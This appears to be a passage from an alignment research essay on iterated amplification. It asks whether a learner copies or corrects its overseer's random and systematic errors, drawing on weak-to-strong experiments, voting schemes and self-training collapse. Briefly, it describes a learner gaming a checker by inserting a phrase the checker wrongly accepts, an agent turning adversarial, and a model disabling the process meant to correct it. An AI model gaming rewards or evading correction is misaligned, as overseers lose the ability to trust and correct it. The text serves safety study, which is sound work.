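Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better than imitating one of them. The averaged ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a formula fitted to them correlated 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so fitting a formula removed little more and still lost some of the exceptions. An amplified overseer that pools many copies' answers may similarly leave less random error for the learner to remove.

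A formula can beat a judge without having learned anything from that judge. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* describes an attempt to predict how professors would later rate graduate students. An admissions committee's judgments had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ratings. Giving equal weight to test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's college produced a correlation of 0.48. So although Kahneman and Klein consider inconsistency the only plausible explanation for Goldberg's result, some of his formulas' success may come from adding up sensible cues rather than from the psychologists' insight into how much each cue matters.

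Formulas have shown an advantage in studies beyond Goldberg's of clinicians. Across the studies that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, the average correlation with the truth was 0.55 for judges and 0.64 for formulas that imitated them. The second figure is calculated as what the judges would have achieved with perfect consistency, and Karelaia and Hogarth point out that a real test would require new cases. The advantage was larger when the environment was predictable and the judges were inconsistent, and smaller when the judges had more expertise or had to find the cues themselves. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) later found that such formulas were more accurate than novices and experts, and concluded that analyses underestimate the formulas' success if they don't correct for flaws such as measurement error.

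All of these formulas were simple weighted sums. With only 11 weights, Goldberg's formulas could not have memorised 861 ratings. They could only fit what the patients had in common, so they missed real exceptions. A neural network has many more weights, so it can keep more of the exceptions, but also more of the noise. Goldberg's result supports the idea that a learner can beat its overseer, but it doesn't show whether a particular network will do so.

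### A test inside amplification

Richard Möhn tried to find out when amplification itself makes failures more common and when it makes them rarer (*Announcing the Farlamp project*). He planned to put deliberate failures into the overseer in Christiano and colleagues' 2018 code and see how they affected the learner. Christiano funded the project.

In his first experiments, Möhn found that the learner became more reliable than the overseer that produced its targets, a result he called encouraging. This is the most direct evidence that distillation can remove some of an amplified overseer's errors, because the targets came from the amplification loop rather than from altered labels in a fixed image dataset.

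This is still weak evidence. Möhn used a tiny model, easy tasks, little data and short training runs, mainly so that he could understand the code and fix mistakes quickly. He warned that this would not yield many insights. His other results either confirmed what he expected from the code or were useless because of his mistakes. A learner is also most likely to find the rule behind its noisy targets when the task is easy.

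Möhn's result is consistent with the original experiments, in which the learner was less accurate than an overseer that was nearly always right. Möhn's overseer failed more often, which gave the learner more room to improve on it. A learner beats its overseer if it removes more errors than it adds. On a hard task, such as comparing two transit designs, it could easily add more than it removes.

Möhn also planned to adapt the code to reinforcement learning, where the overseer would score the learner's answers. He left alignment research in 2020 without finishing that part of the project.

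### When the overseer gives rewards

Christiano argued in 2016 that random failures should do less damage in reinforcement learning. If an overseer fails 1 per cent of the time, he wrote, the reward changes by only 0.01, so the learner should still avoid very bad actions.

To see why, suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1. Let $r(a)$ be the reward that answer $a$ deserves and $f(a)$ the reward that it gets when the overseer fails. The average reward for the answer is then

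$$\tilde r(a) = 0.99\,r(a) + 0.01\,f(a),$$

which differs from $r(a)$ by at most 0.01. For example, the learner might propose building the river tunnel without surveying the ground, which deserves a reward of 0, or doing the survey first, which deserves 0.9. Even if every failure favours skipping the survey, the average rewards are 0.01 and 0.891. A learner that looks for the highest average reward will always do the survey.

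A learner that imitates the overseer could do worse. If the overseer approves of skipping the survey in 1 per cent of its sessions, a learner that copies its answers with the same frequencies will also skip it 1 per cent of the time. Christiano therefore thought imitation needed a separate step to make the overseer more reliable, such as having several copies of it vote.

Much higher rates of random error may also be tolerable. Suppose the overseer gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, but gives the opposite reward 20 per cent of the time. Right answers then earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so the learner still does best by being right. With an error rate of $p$, the gap shrinks from 1 to $1-2p$ and disappears at $p = 1/2$. The learner needs more attempts to detect a smaller gap, because any single wrong answer may earn full reward.

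Christiano's argument works less well for choices between good answers. If one transit design deserves a reward of 0.800 and the other 0.795, a failure rate of 1 per cent can reverse their order. That might not matter if the designs are nearly equally good. But it would matter if the scale ran from 0 for the destruction of the city to 1 for an ideal outcome, because a very costly mistake about a tunnel might change the reward by less than 0.01.

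The limits on the reward also matter. If a failing overseer could give a reward of 1,000, a 1 per cent chance of failure would add 10 to an answer's average reward, far more than any good answer could earn. Christiano also acknowledged that imperfect training may leave a learner with some chance of choosing a bad action even when the average rewards clearly favour a good one. That chance could become too large once many copies of the learner work together.

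Most importantly, the failure rate has to be about 1 per cent for every answer, not just on average. An overseer that judges 99 per cent of proposals correctly might still always approve one kind of bad proposal. The average reward for that kind of proposal would then be wrong by much more than 0.01, and a learner seeking high rewards would be likely to find it.

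## What does the model learn if the errors are systematic?

Suppose the overseer in the pump example still gets a fifth of the questions wrong, but its errors are no longer random. The wrong answers are now exactly the ones about tunnels in clay, so the type of ground predicts every mistake. Water seeps through clay very slowly, so the overseer concludes that these tunnels will stay dry and answers "no". They need pumps anyway, because rain runs in at the entrances.

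The rule "yes, except in clay" fits all 25 targets, 20 of which are "yes" and 5 "no". Training therefore favours this rule, and a learner that adopts it will be wrong about every clay tunnel.

With more targets, the learner copies a systematic mistake more exactly. Suppose the share of clay in the ground is spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, and the overseer wrongly answers "no" whenever it is above 80 per cent. The learner can locate the point where the answers change to within about 4 percentage points with 25 targets, and to within about 0.04 points with 2,500, but it still has no evidence about the rain. A learner with only five targets, four "yes" and one "no", might ignore the "no", answer "yes" every time and always be right.

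A test on new targets would give a higher score to the learner that copied the mistake. If the developer holds back 1,000 targets, that learner matches all of them, while the correct learner, which answers "yes" for every tunnel, matches only 800. The formula for estimating accuracy under random errors wouldn't fix this, because repeated sessions never disagree and the developer would estimate the overseer's error rate at zero. The formula would then reverse the learners' true accuracies, giving 100 per cent to the one that copied the mistake and 80 per cent to the correct one.

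Social scientists who use language models to label texts face the same problem. According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), random errors mainly make measurements less reliable, but systematic errors can lead to wrong conclusions even in large samples.

An overseer that makes more mistakes can therefore be a better teacher. If another overseer made random errors 30 per cent of the time, a learner that followed the majority of 25 targets would learn the wrong answer only about 2 per cent of the time. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) makes a similar mathematical argument that a supervisor's value depends on which of its errors a particular student inherits, so accuracy alone is a poor way to choose a supervisor.

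### Where the errors come from

$H$ made the mistake about clay by asking how fast water seeps through it but not how else water might get in. A copy of $X$ correctly replied "very slowly". Every sub-answer is right, so checking them would not expose the error. $H'$, the model that imitates $H$, would also learn to leave out the second question, and could repeat the omission in millions of sessions.

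$H$ could also ask about the rain and then give it too little weight, perhaps after years of working in a dry city. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) criticises the habit of treating people's labelling errors as random. Some errors come from ambiguous cases or from a labeller's changing state, but others come from the labeller's steady tendencies. Using several people would help if their tendencies differed, but $H'$ would still learn any that they shared.

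The error might instead come from the copies. If $X$ learned about tunnels from texts that describe clay as watertight, every copy may answer that clay tunnels stay dry. A model from another developer may give the same answer, since Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. An extra sub-question would fix the first error, and a second person might notice the bias in the weighting, but neither would correct a false answer that every copy gives.

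### Voting on questions that most copies get wrong

Christiano's name for combining copies so that the group fails less often than one copy is reliability amplification, and his main idea for doing it is a vote. A vote helps if each copy is usually right about the question. Suppose instead that each copy has a 70 per cent chance of being wrong about a clay tunnel, independently of the others. The probability that at least two out of three are wrong is

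$$3\times 0.7^2\times 0.3 + 0.7^3 = 0.784,$$

so the vote fails 78 per cent of the time. If clay tunnels are a fifth of the total and each copy is wrong about 5 per cent of the others, the results are as follows.

| Copies voting | Wrong on clay tunnels | Wrong on other tunnels | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 5% | 18.0% |
| 3 | 78% | 0.7% | 16.3% |
| 5 | 84% | 0.1% | 16.8% |
| 25 | 98% | almost 0% | 19.7% |

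Voting among three copies lowers the overall error rate, which could hide that the answers about clay have become worse. Voting among 25 copies raises even the overall rate.

Voting also removes most of the disagreement that might make a developer suspicious. Two single copies would disagree about a clay tunnel 42 per cent of the time, but two groups of 25 would disagree only about 3 per cent.

Distillation can do the same thing without any vote. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for every clay tunnel, but 70 per cent of the overseer's targets are "no". A learner that gives the most common answer will say "no" for all of them, so it will be wrong even about the 30 per cent that the overseer got right.

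A commenter on Christiano's proposal wrote that voting seems to work only if the agent's chance of failure is small on every input, and that it makes failure even more likely on questions where the agent is already very likely to fail. The commenter then realised that Christiano had set such questions aside as a separate problem, which he calls security amplification.

### Security amplification

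Security amplification is meant to make it harder to find an input on which an agent is likely to fail. Christiano prefers to measure this difficulty rather than the share of inputs that cause failure, because nobody will come across a bad input in practice if finding one is hard enough. He also wants a method that works without first identifying the bad inputs.

He suggests meta-execution, in which no copy sees the whole input. Each copy sees either a small piece or a description with placeholders for the pieces. His example is an agent that fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". A different copy could handle each word, while others reason about a claim that somebody is not doing [x]. The group might then understand the sentence without any copy seeing the phrase.

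This could help in the clay example if the copies err because they apply a false rule whenever they see "clay" and "pumps" together. One copy could estimate the seepage, another could estimate the rainfall at the entrances, and a third could add the two without knowing that the ground is clay. But somebody still has to think of the rain, so the method would not add a consideration that $H$ always omits.

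Christiano describes several other limits. Some human intuitions may not break down into smaller parts. A bad argument might remain convincing however abstractly the copies examine it, although he found it hard to think of a plausible example. The method is meant to remove weaknesses that come from the human, not those that training adds. In his 2016 proposal, he called it an open question whether meta-execution could work at all, and he later added that it can't work on its own.

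The clay error may also be too common for this approach. Christiano's trigger is an unusual phrase that the copies can avoid accidentally producing. He thought it would be fair to give up if an agent failed whenever it saw something as ordinary as "one more", because such an agent is not secure enough to start with. An overseer that fails on a fifth of all questions is closer to that case.

### Students that outperform their teachers

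So far, the learner has had no information about pumps except the targets. This was also true of the models in the 2018 experiments, which began by answering at random. But a language model has already trained on a lot of text, perhaps including an engineering manual that explains why clay tunnels need pumps. Training on the targets might then bring out the answer it learned from the manual instead of teaching it the overseer's mistake.

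Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this possibility at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family, which is now several generations old. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new questions, then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers. They measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

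$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}},$$

where the ceiling is the score of the larger model trained on correct answers. In one test with photographs, the supervisor was right 56.6 per cent of the time, the student 64.2 per cent and the ceiling model 74.9 per cent. The student therefore recovered $7.6/18.3$, or about 42 per cent, of the gap.

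| Task | Share of the gap recovered with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the two models were closer in size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% |

In nearly every setting the student did better than its supervisor. This is the strongest evidence against the pessimistic view that a student just copies its supervisor's errors, because the errors here were systematic. They were the errors a less capable model makes, and they depended on the question.

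Burns and colleagues got much better results on the language questions when they added a "confidence loss" to the training. This term strengthens the student's own confident answers even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the share of the gap recovered rose from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. The method did not work everywhere, and it sometimes made results worse when the two models were similar in size.

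### Whether the students copied the errors

The students did copy some errors. Burns and colleagues found that after ordinary training, students' agreement with their supervisors was consistently high, and often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy. Agreement can exceed the supervisor's accuracy only if the student sometimes gives the same wrong answer.

Longer training also made some students worse. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before the end of the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the peak would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language questions, but finding the peak requires the correct answers. Stopping when the student best matched the supervisor's labels was about 10 points worse than stopping at the peak, for the same reason that a test on the overseer's targets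 favours the wrong learner in the clay example.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that large models may have trouble fitting small models' errors, at least with limited data.

They also found signs that training on flawed labels can make the right answer easier to extract from a model. They used correct answers to fit a linear classifier to the model's internal activity. Its average accuracy was 72 per cent on the original model and 78 per cent after the model had trained on the supervisor's labels. Training the whole model on correct answers gave 82 per cent. A learner might therefore answer "no" for a clay tunnel even though its internal activity contains better information, but the developer would need some correct answers to extract it.

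The most relevant experiments for clay tunnels varied the kind of error but not the number of errors. In one, the supervisor was a linear classifier that could use only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers perfectly, and it barely improved on them. When Burns and colleagues instead flipped correct labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as the supervisor's, the student became much more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

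They then combined the two by taking a supervisor whose answers the student could reproduce and adding random errors to those answers. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been without the random errors. It had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, just as a learner would ignore an overseer's occasional misreading of a depth but copy its consistent mistake about clay.

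Another test flipped the labels of the longest questions. Length is easy to recognise, and the students learned these errors much faster than those of a real supervisor. In the most extreme test, each question ended with a sentence giving the supervisor's opinion, so the student could match the labels by repeating it. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent with ordinary training, and from about 80 per cent to 4.6 per cent with the confidence loss.

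Burns and colleagues tried leaving doubtful labels out of training, keeping only those about which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when about 60 per cent of the labels were correct, but stopped helping once 70 to 80 per cent were. It would not help with tunnels in clay if the overseer were as confident about them as about the rest.

Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic about human supervisors. A future model will have trained on huge amounts of human writing, so it may predict human errors much more easily than their students predicted the errors of small models. The answers to many of their test questions may also have appeared in some form in the students' earlier training. The photograph test avoided this second problem because the student had never trained on labelled images.

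### The same error rate with different errors

Xu, James and Ryu (2026) make the same comparison with medical images in *From Theory to Decision Rule*. They used BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical pictures and their captions, to label images for a smaller network. They then made a second set of labels by randomly changing correct ones until the error rate matched BiomedCLIP's. They mixed both sets with 100 expert labels. The scores below are AUCs, the probability that the trained network ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

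| Images | Error rate of the cheap labels | Score with BiomedCLIP's errors | Score with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph-node tissue, with or without cancer | 27.2% | 0.847 | 0.958 |
| Skin lesions, eight diagnoses | 20.5% | 0.605 | 0.798 |
| Chest X-rays, 15 findings | 28.3% | 0.619 | 0.575 |

Random errors did much less harm in the first two cases. The lymph-node comparison is cleaner, because for the skin lesions BiomedCLIP judged only whether a lesion was malignant, and that single judgment was used for eight diagnoses.

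The chest X-rays are an exception because most findings are rare. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 patients have a condition. Randomly changing 28.3 per cent of the labels would leave about 7 of those 10 marked as having it, along with about 280 healthy patients. BiomedCLIP judged only whether an X-ray looked abnormal, but this still gave the network some information about who was ill. Systematic errors can therefore be less harmful than random ones if the wrong labels still carry information about the right answer.

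On the lymph-node images, adding labels with systematic errors helped when the network had few expert labels and hurt when it had many. With 10 expert labels, adding 50,000 from BiomedCLIP raised the network's score from 0.579 to 0.846. With 5,000 expert labels, the network scored 0.970 on its own. Adding 1,000 labels from BiomedCLIP lowered this to 0.954, adding 5,000 lowered it to 0.937 and adding 50,000 lowered it to 0.874. BiomedCLIP's labels helped until the network could do better than BiomedCLIP without them, and after that they taught it BiomedCLIP's mistakes.

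Larger networks had the same limit. Xu and colleagues tried six networks, the largest with 11 times as many parameters as the smallest, and all six scored between 0.841 and 0.865 when BiomedCLIP's labels dominated the training. In the OpenAI experiments, however, larger students copied fewer mistakes. This is probably because the language models had already learned a lot about the questions, whereas most of the image networks had trained on everyday photographs, which contain little information about cancer in lymph nodes. If so, a larger model helps only to the extent that it has more relevant knowledge.

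### When the overseer scores the answers

When an overseer scores answers instead of supplying them, the learner can also change how often the overseer makes a mistake. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews research on reinforcement learning in which an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong. A learner can learn to trigger a systematic error, such as one that depends on an answer's format or a keyword, but not a random one.

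Suppose the checker accepts every right answer, but also accepts any wrong cost estimate that contains the phrase "contingency included". If 5 per cent of wrong estimates contain the phrase at first, the checker wrongly accepts only that 5 per cent. Once the learner puts the phrase in every estimate, the checker accepts every wrong estimate.

The developer could therefore predict little about the result from the error rate before training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which checkers consistently gave the wrong reward to answers with a certain property. Depending on the type of error, training was merely slower, plateaued or collapsed.

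### Whether a learner copies or corrects

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three explanations from earlier work for why some students outperform their teachers: the student can represent more than the teacher, its training penalises complicated solutions more strongly, or its training stops before it has absorbed the teacher's errors. In each case, something keeps the student from fully matching the teacher.

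An inequality discussed in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) expresses this more precisely:

$$\text{Error}_{\text{student}} \le \text{Error}_{\text{teacher}} - (\text{Misfit} - \epsilon).$$

The misfit is how much the student's predictions differ from the teacher's labels, and $\epsilon$ is a remainder that is zero in ideal cases. A learner that matches every target about clay has no misfit, so the inequality doesn't guarantee any improvement. But a learner that contradicted the overseer at random would have a large misfit and be less accurate. The inequality rests on assumptions that rule this out, often including that the student can represent the correct rule.

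A learner may start with the right answer and lose it with more training. For example, after reading the engineering manual, a learner might give odds of 99 to 1 that clay tunnels need pumps. If it treats each target as independent evidence that is right 80 per cent of the time, every "no" for a clay tunnel divides those odds by $0.8/0.2=4$. After three, the odds still favour pumps by 99 to 64, but after four they favour "no" by 256 to 99. Neural networks don't calculate odds in this way, but the example shows how a repeated mistake can overwhelm good prior information if the learner treats each repetition as independent evidence. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) recommends that a strong model avoid training too long on a weak one's labels.

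The student also needs information that the teacher lacks or did not use. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses teachers that rely on a misleading feature, which accompanies the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. In its mathematical model, the student picks up less of the teacher's reliance on such a feature when student and teacher represent it less similarly.

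This makes correction harder in amplification than in the OpenAI experiments, because the copies that supply the sub-answers are recent versions of the learner. If $H$ forgot to ask about rain, the learner may still know the relevant facts from the manual and could depart from the targets in the right direction. But if every copy answers that clay tunnels stay dry, the learner probably starts with the same mistake, and the targets reinforce it.

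## Do errors shrink or grow over repeated rounds?

Copies of the trained model help to answer the next round's questions, so a mistake that survives one round can enter many training targets in the next. If a group consults ten copies that are each independently wrong 1 per cent of the time, and one wrong reply spoils the result, the group is wrong 9.6 per cent of the time. If the next model learns to fail at that rate, a group that consults ten copies of it will, under the same assumptions, be wrong 63 per cent of the time.

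In 2016, Christiano expected that capability amplification, his term for combining copies of a model to answer harder questions, would make failures more common in each round unless something else reduced them. Reliability amplification is the step meant to reduce them.

### A vote among three agents

Christiano's proposal starts with three agents, which could be copies of one model. They discuss the question, and each proposes an answer. Each agent then approves as many of the three proposals as it likes, and the group picks at random among those with the most approvals.

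Suppose each agent fails with probability $\epsilon$, independently of the others. Christiano was mainly worried about an agent that stops trying to help and acts as an adversary, but the calculation is much the same for an honest mistake. The probability that at least two of the three agents fail is

$$v = 3\epsilon^2(1-\epsilon)+\epsilon^3 = 3\epsilon^2-2\epsilon^3,$$

which is about 3 in 10,000 if $\epsilon$ is 1 per cent.

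Exactly one agent fails much more often, about 3 per cent of the time. The result then depends on whether the two sound agents recognise the bad proposal. If they can't, the group picks at random and takes the bad proposal in a third of these cases, so its overall failure rate is about 1 per cent, the same as a single agent's. If they always recognise it, the group fails only with probability $v$. Christiano regards this reduction, from $\epsilon$ to the order of $\epsilon^2$, as the best case.

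Real agents would probably fall in between. If the sound agents reject the bad proposal nine times out of ten, the vote lowers the failure rate from 1 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. A vote among three such groups could then lower it to about 0.1 per cent, if groups recognise bad proposals as well as single agents do. Christiano therefore hopes that any real advantage over chance will be enough.

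The sound agents also have to agree on a good answer. An ordinary computer can guard against faults by doing a calculation three times and taking the majority result, because all the correct runs give the same number. But a question such as how to design a city's transit system may have many good answers, so sound agents may choose different ones. Christiano imagines a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each agent picks an answer at random. If the agents with good answers can't agree on one of them, they can't single out the bad answer, and the failure rate stays at 1 per cent.

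Agents find it harder to agree over a series of decisions. Suppose three agents plan a city's railways one line at a time, and each has its own plan for the whole network. The group votes for the first line in one agent's plan. If that agent fails later, the other two can't easily continue, because they don't know what the first line was for. Christiano's solution is for the agents to develop a shared plan that any of them could continue.

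The agents' abilities also have to be roughly equal. A failing agent that is much cleverer than the two sound ones can, even without winning the vote, tip the choice between their proposals towards the one with a flaw that neither of them can see. Copies of one model meet this condition, but they are more likely than different models to make the same mistake.

Finally, the agents need enough time to work on their own proposals and criticise each other's, so a vote that makes the group more reliable may also make it less capable.

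### Gaining capability and reliability together

Christiano wanted to know when a combination of both kinds of amplification would leave the system more capable and more reliable than before. Suppose one step of capability amplification raises capability by $\Delta'$ but multiplies the failure rate by $R'$, and one vote divides the failure rate by $R$ but lowers capability by $\Delta$. His condition is

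$$\frac{\Delta'}{\log R'} > \frac{\Delta}{\log R}.$$

The left side is the capability gained per unit of reliability lost, and the right side is the capability given up per unit of reliability regained.

For example, suppose a step of capability amplification adds 3 points of capability and makes failures ten times as common. Suppose also that each vote removes 2 points of capability and divides the failure rate by 34, as a perfect vote does when the failure rate is 1 per cent. Restoring the original failure rate then takes about two-thirds of a vote and removes 1.3 points, leaving a net gain of 1.7 points. If each vote only divides the failure rate by 3, restoring the original rate takes about 2.1 votes and removes 4.2 points, more than the 3 points gained.

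When a vote reduces failures from $\epsilon$ to the order of $\epsilon^2$, $R$ grows as $\epsilon$ shrinks, so the condition almost certainly holds once failures are rare enough. When a vote only reduces failures by a constant factor, whether the condition holds depends on the numbers. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but not certain, that some method would satisfy it. He also wrote that if reliability amplification doesn't work well, cascading failures could be fatal to the idea of building a powerful aligned agent out of weaker ones.

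### The failure rate over several rounds

Suppose every question requires ten sub-answers, all of which have to be right, and a perfect vote among three copies decides each one. If a single copy fails with probability $\epsilon$ in one round, the next model fails with probability

$$\epsilon_{\text{next}} = 1-(1-v)^{10}, \qquad v = 3\epsilon^2-2\epsilon^3,$$

assuming for now that distillation neither adds nor removes errors. The last column shows what happens if the three voters always make the same mistakes, so that $v=\epsilon$ and the vote has no effect.

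| Round | Independent errors, starting at 1% | Independent errors, starting at 5% | Shared errors, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 7% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 0.03% | 13% | 63% |
| 3 | 0.0002% | 39% | almost 100% |

If errors are independent, the failure rate falls towards zero over repeated rounds when it starts below about 3.5 per cent, and rises until failures dominate when it starts above that. When the failure rate $\epsilon$ is small, the rate in the next round is roughly $30\epsilon^2$, which is smaller than $\epsilon$ only if $\epsilon$ is below about 1 in 30. A developer who measured a failure rate of 3 per cent with a slightly flawed test could easily have a true rate above the threshold.

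Distillation can also add errors. If it adds half a percentage point each round, a failure rate that starts at 1 per cent settles at about 0.6 per cent instead of approaching zero. If it adds more than about 0.85 points, the failure rate eventually rises whatever its starting value. In the parcel puzzle, the learner was always a little less accurate than its overseer, whereas Möhn's learner was more reliable than an overseer with deliberate failures, so distillation could raise or lower the failure rate.

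Shared errors do much more damage than independent ones. Suppose 1 per cent of the copies' answers are wrong, and the voters share 7.5 per cent of those errors. The next model then also fails about 1 per cent of the time, so even this little sharing cancels the benefit of the vote. Because the vote has removed most of the independent errors, about three-quarters of the remaining ones are shared. If the learner reproduces the shared errors and the next three voters share them again, the failure rate rises to about 7 per cent in the following round.

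A failure rate that holds steady for one round is not necessarily safe. The developer also needs to know how many of the failures the copies share, which repeated votes don't reveal. The error model is also too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes every question has the same chance of failure, whereas voting makes errors more likely on questions that most copies get wrong.

It is too harsh in another respect, because not every answer depends on ten sub-answers all being right. An estimate based on the median cost of twenty finished tunnels can change very little when a few of the figures are wrong. If $H$ could split every question so that a few wrong sub-answers did little harm, capability amplification might not reduce reliability at all. Christiano thought this was possible, but harder than keeping the two steps separate.

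### Hidden errors and imperfect imitations

Luca Rade, who argued that the learner loses information held only in the overseer's memory, accepts for the sake of argument that voting will almost certainly remove any error a sound agent could identify. But if nobody can identify an error, thousands of copies may carry it into the next round, where it affects different questions in different ways. Distillation then teaches the learner all of the resulting mistakes. A person could prevent this by checking everything the copies do, but Rade thinks a group whose every step a person can check won't become much more capable than that person.

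His main concern is corrigibility, roughly an agent's disposition to do what its operators want and let them correct it. The learner sees corrigible behaviour but not the concept behind it, so it learns an approximation, and the next learner approximates that approximation. Voting keeps each model close to the others in its generation, but they can all move away from what people originally wanted.

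Rade compares this movement to a random walk in many dimensions, with thousands of extremely small steps in each round. A random walk covers less distance than the number of steps may suggest, because the steps partly cancel. After 10,000 one-centimetre steps in random directions, a walker is typically about a metre from the start, compared with 100 metres if every step goes the same way. The comparison also leaves out anything that pulls the walker back. A few real tunnel bills in each round would correct the cost estimates, just as lookups kept the answers to the parcel puzzle from drifting.

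Rade doesn't estimate how large the steps would be, and he argues only that his five problems together lead to failure. Still, copies of one model probably share many of their errors, so the steps may not cancel. Corrigibility also has no outside check comparable to a tunnel bill. So his argument is weak for questions with regular outside checks but much stronger for questions of values.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, doubts that anyone can build a large, dependable system out of imperfect imitations. In a 2018 exchange with Christiano, he argued that training a model to do something produces a model that mostly does it, with odd exceptions he calls "squiggles". For example, an image classifier may name the wrong object after a barely visible change to a photograph.

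Even if such exceptions are rare, they could matter, because Yudkowsky expects a system that searches hard for good answers to generate unusual inputs, which are where a model's exceptions are likely to be. For example, if $H$ asks copies to estimate the costs of 10,000 tunnel designs and picks the one with the lowest estimate, $H$ will tend to pick a design whose cost the copies have badly underestimated, even though no one intended to search for errors.

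Yudkowsky also distrusts amplification because it is indirect. He argues that if people could recognise steps of reasoning that add up to an intelligent and trustworthy system, they would already know enough to build one directly. He compares amplification to building an aeroplane by joining birds together, which would still require people to understand aerodynamics.

Christiano replied that when a system starts to produce new kinds of input, its developers can train it on those inputs and repeat this until the system stops changing. He thought the evidence so far suggested that neural networks trained this way make few mistakes in total. He thought the harder problem was a rare failure that nobody can recover from, such as a model disabling the process meant to correct it. To prevent this, the model only has to keep well away from disasters, rather than match the intended behaviour exactly.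 Christiano hoped that this would not be much harder to learn than the task alone.

This is a good reply to the claim that small imperfections must lead to catastrophe, but it gives less reason to expect accuracy. When the learner departs from the overseer's answers, retraining on new inputs moves it back toward them, even if the learner was right. A model could also never come close to catastrophe and still wrongly estimate that the river tunnel will cost $1.3 billion.

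The aeroplane argument is too broad if it rules out every method that improves a system in rounds. AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level that way, and the systems in the 2018 experiments solved all five of their puzzles. Yudkowsky thinks AlphaGo's training differs from the kind of recursion he objects to, and the rules of Go do provide an outside check on that training.

### Models trained on their own majority answers

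Evidence about many rounds of training comes from language models that learn from their own majority answers. A vote among many attempts replaces amplification, and training the model towards the winning answer replaces distillation. The process involves no people and doesn't split questions into smaller ones.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, gave a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model 16 problems at a time and had it attempt each one 32 times. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it reached the most common answer among the 32, and 0 otherwise. The researchers did not use the correct answers to train this model, but they did use them to train a second model for comparison. They tested both models on competition problems that neither had trained on.

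At first, the self-trained model improved about as fast as the one trained on correct answers. Its best score was about twice its score before training. On two of the three training sets, it essentially matched the other model's best score. On the third, a set of 17,398 harder problems, it peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then got much worse, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving.

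The reward jumped just as the accuracy fell. The self-trained model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. This earned the maximum reward because 32 identical answers always agree with the majority. The same thing happened on one of the easier training sets when the researchers trained the model for more than two passes through the problems.

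Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse:

- They stopped training at the peak, which they found by testing the model on a small set of problems with known answers. One per cent of the training problems was enough.
- They had the original model vote once on every problem and kept those answers as fixed targets. Training became much more stable, and the model did about as well as before.
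- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. The model kept improving for three passes, even when the researchers identified the easy problems by how often the attempts agreed.

Fixed targets worked, which suggests that repeatedly updating the targets caused much of the damage. Amplification can't simply keep its targets fixed, because it relies on better copies producing better targets in later rounds.

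In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) looked for settings that would avoid the collapse. They tried five ways of rewarding a model for agreement or confidence, and tuned each separately. In nearly every case, accuracy rose and then fell, and the settings mainly affected how soon it fell. Even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

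They also worked out why a majority vote can make a mistake permanent. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the answer that currently wins the vote. If training fully optimised the reward in a single round, that probability would become

$$p_{\text{next}} = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)},$$

where a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its previous version. Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the winning answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not the answer is correct.

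Suppose a model gives $1.3 billion for the river tunnel 40 per cent of the time, the correct $1.95 billion 35 per cent of the time, and other answers otherwise. If each round multiplies the odds of the most common answer by 4, the wrong answer rises to 73, 91 and then 98 per cent, and the right one falls to about 1 per cent. Real training makes only part of this change in each round, but He and colleagues prove that it leads to the same result if the most common answer stays the same and its probability keeps rising.

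When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, and rewarded it for confidence, in 22 cases it only became surer of the answer it already preferred. Its answer changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one.

Training on wrong answers was not always harmful, however. In another experiment, the model trained on its own majority answers to just 32 problems. Nearly all of those answers were wrong, and the model learned them, but it still improved on other problems. Training sets of 32 or 128 problems never caused a collapse, whereas sets of 512 or more did. The researchers suggest that a model can memorise a few answers without changing how it approaches other questions. Amplification uses far too many training questions for this effect to be a reliable protection.

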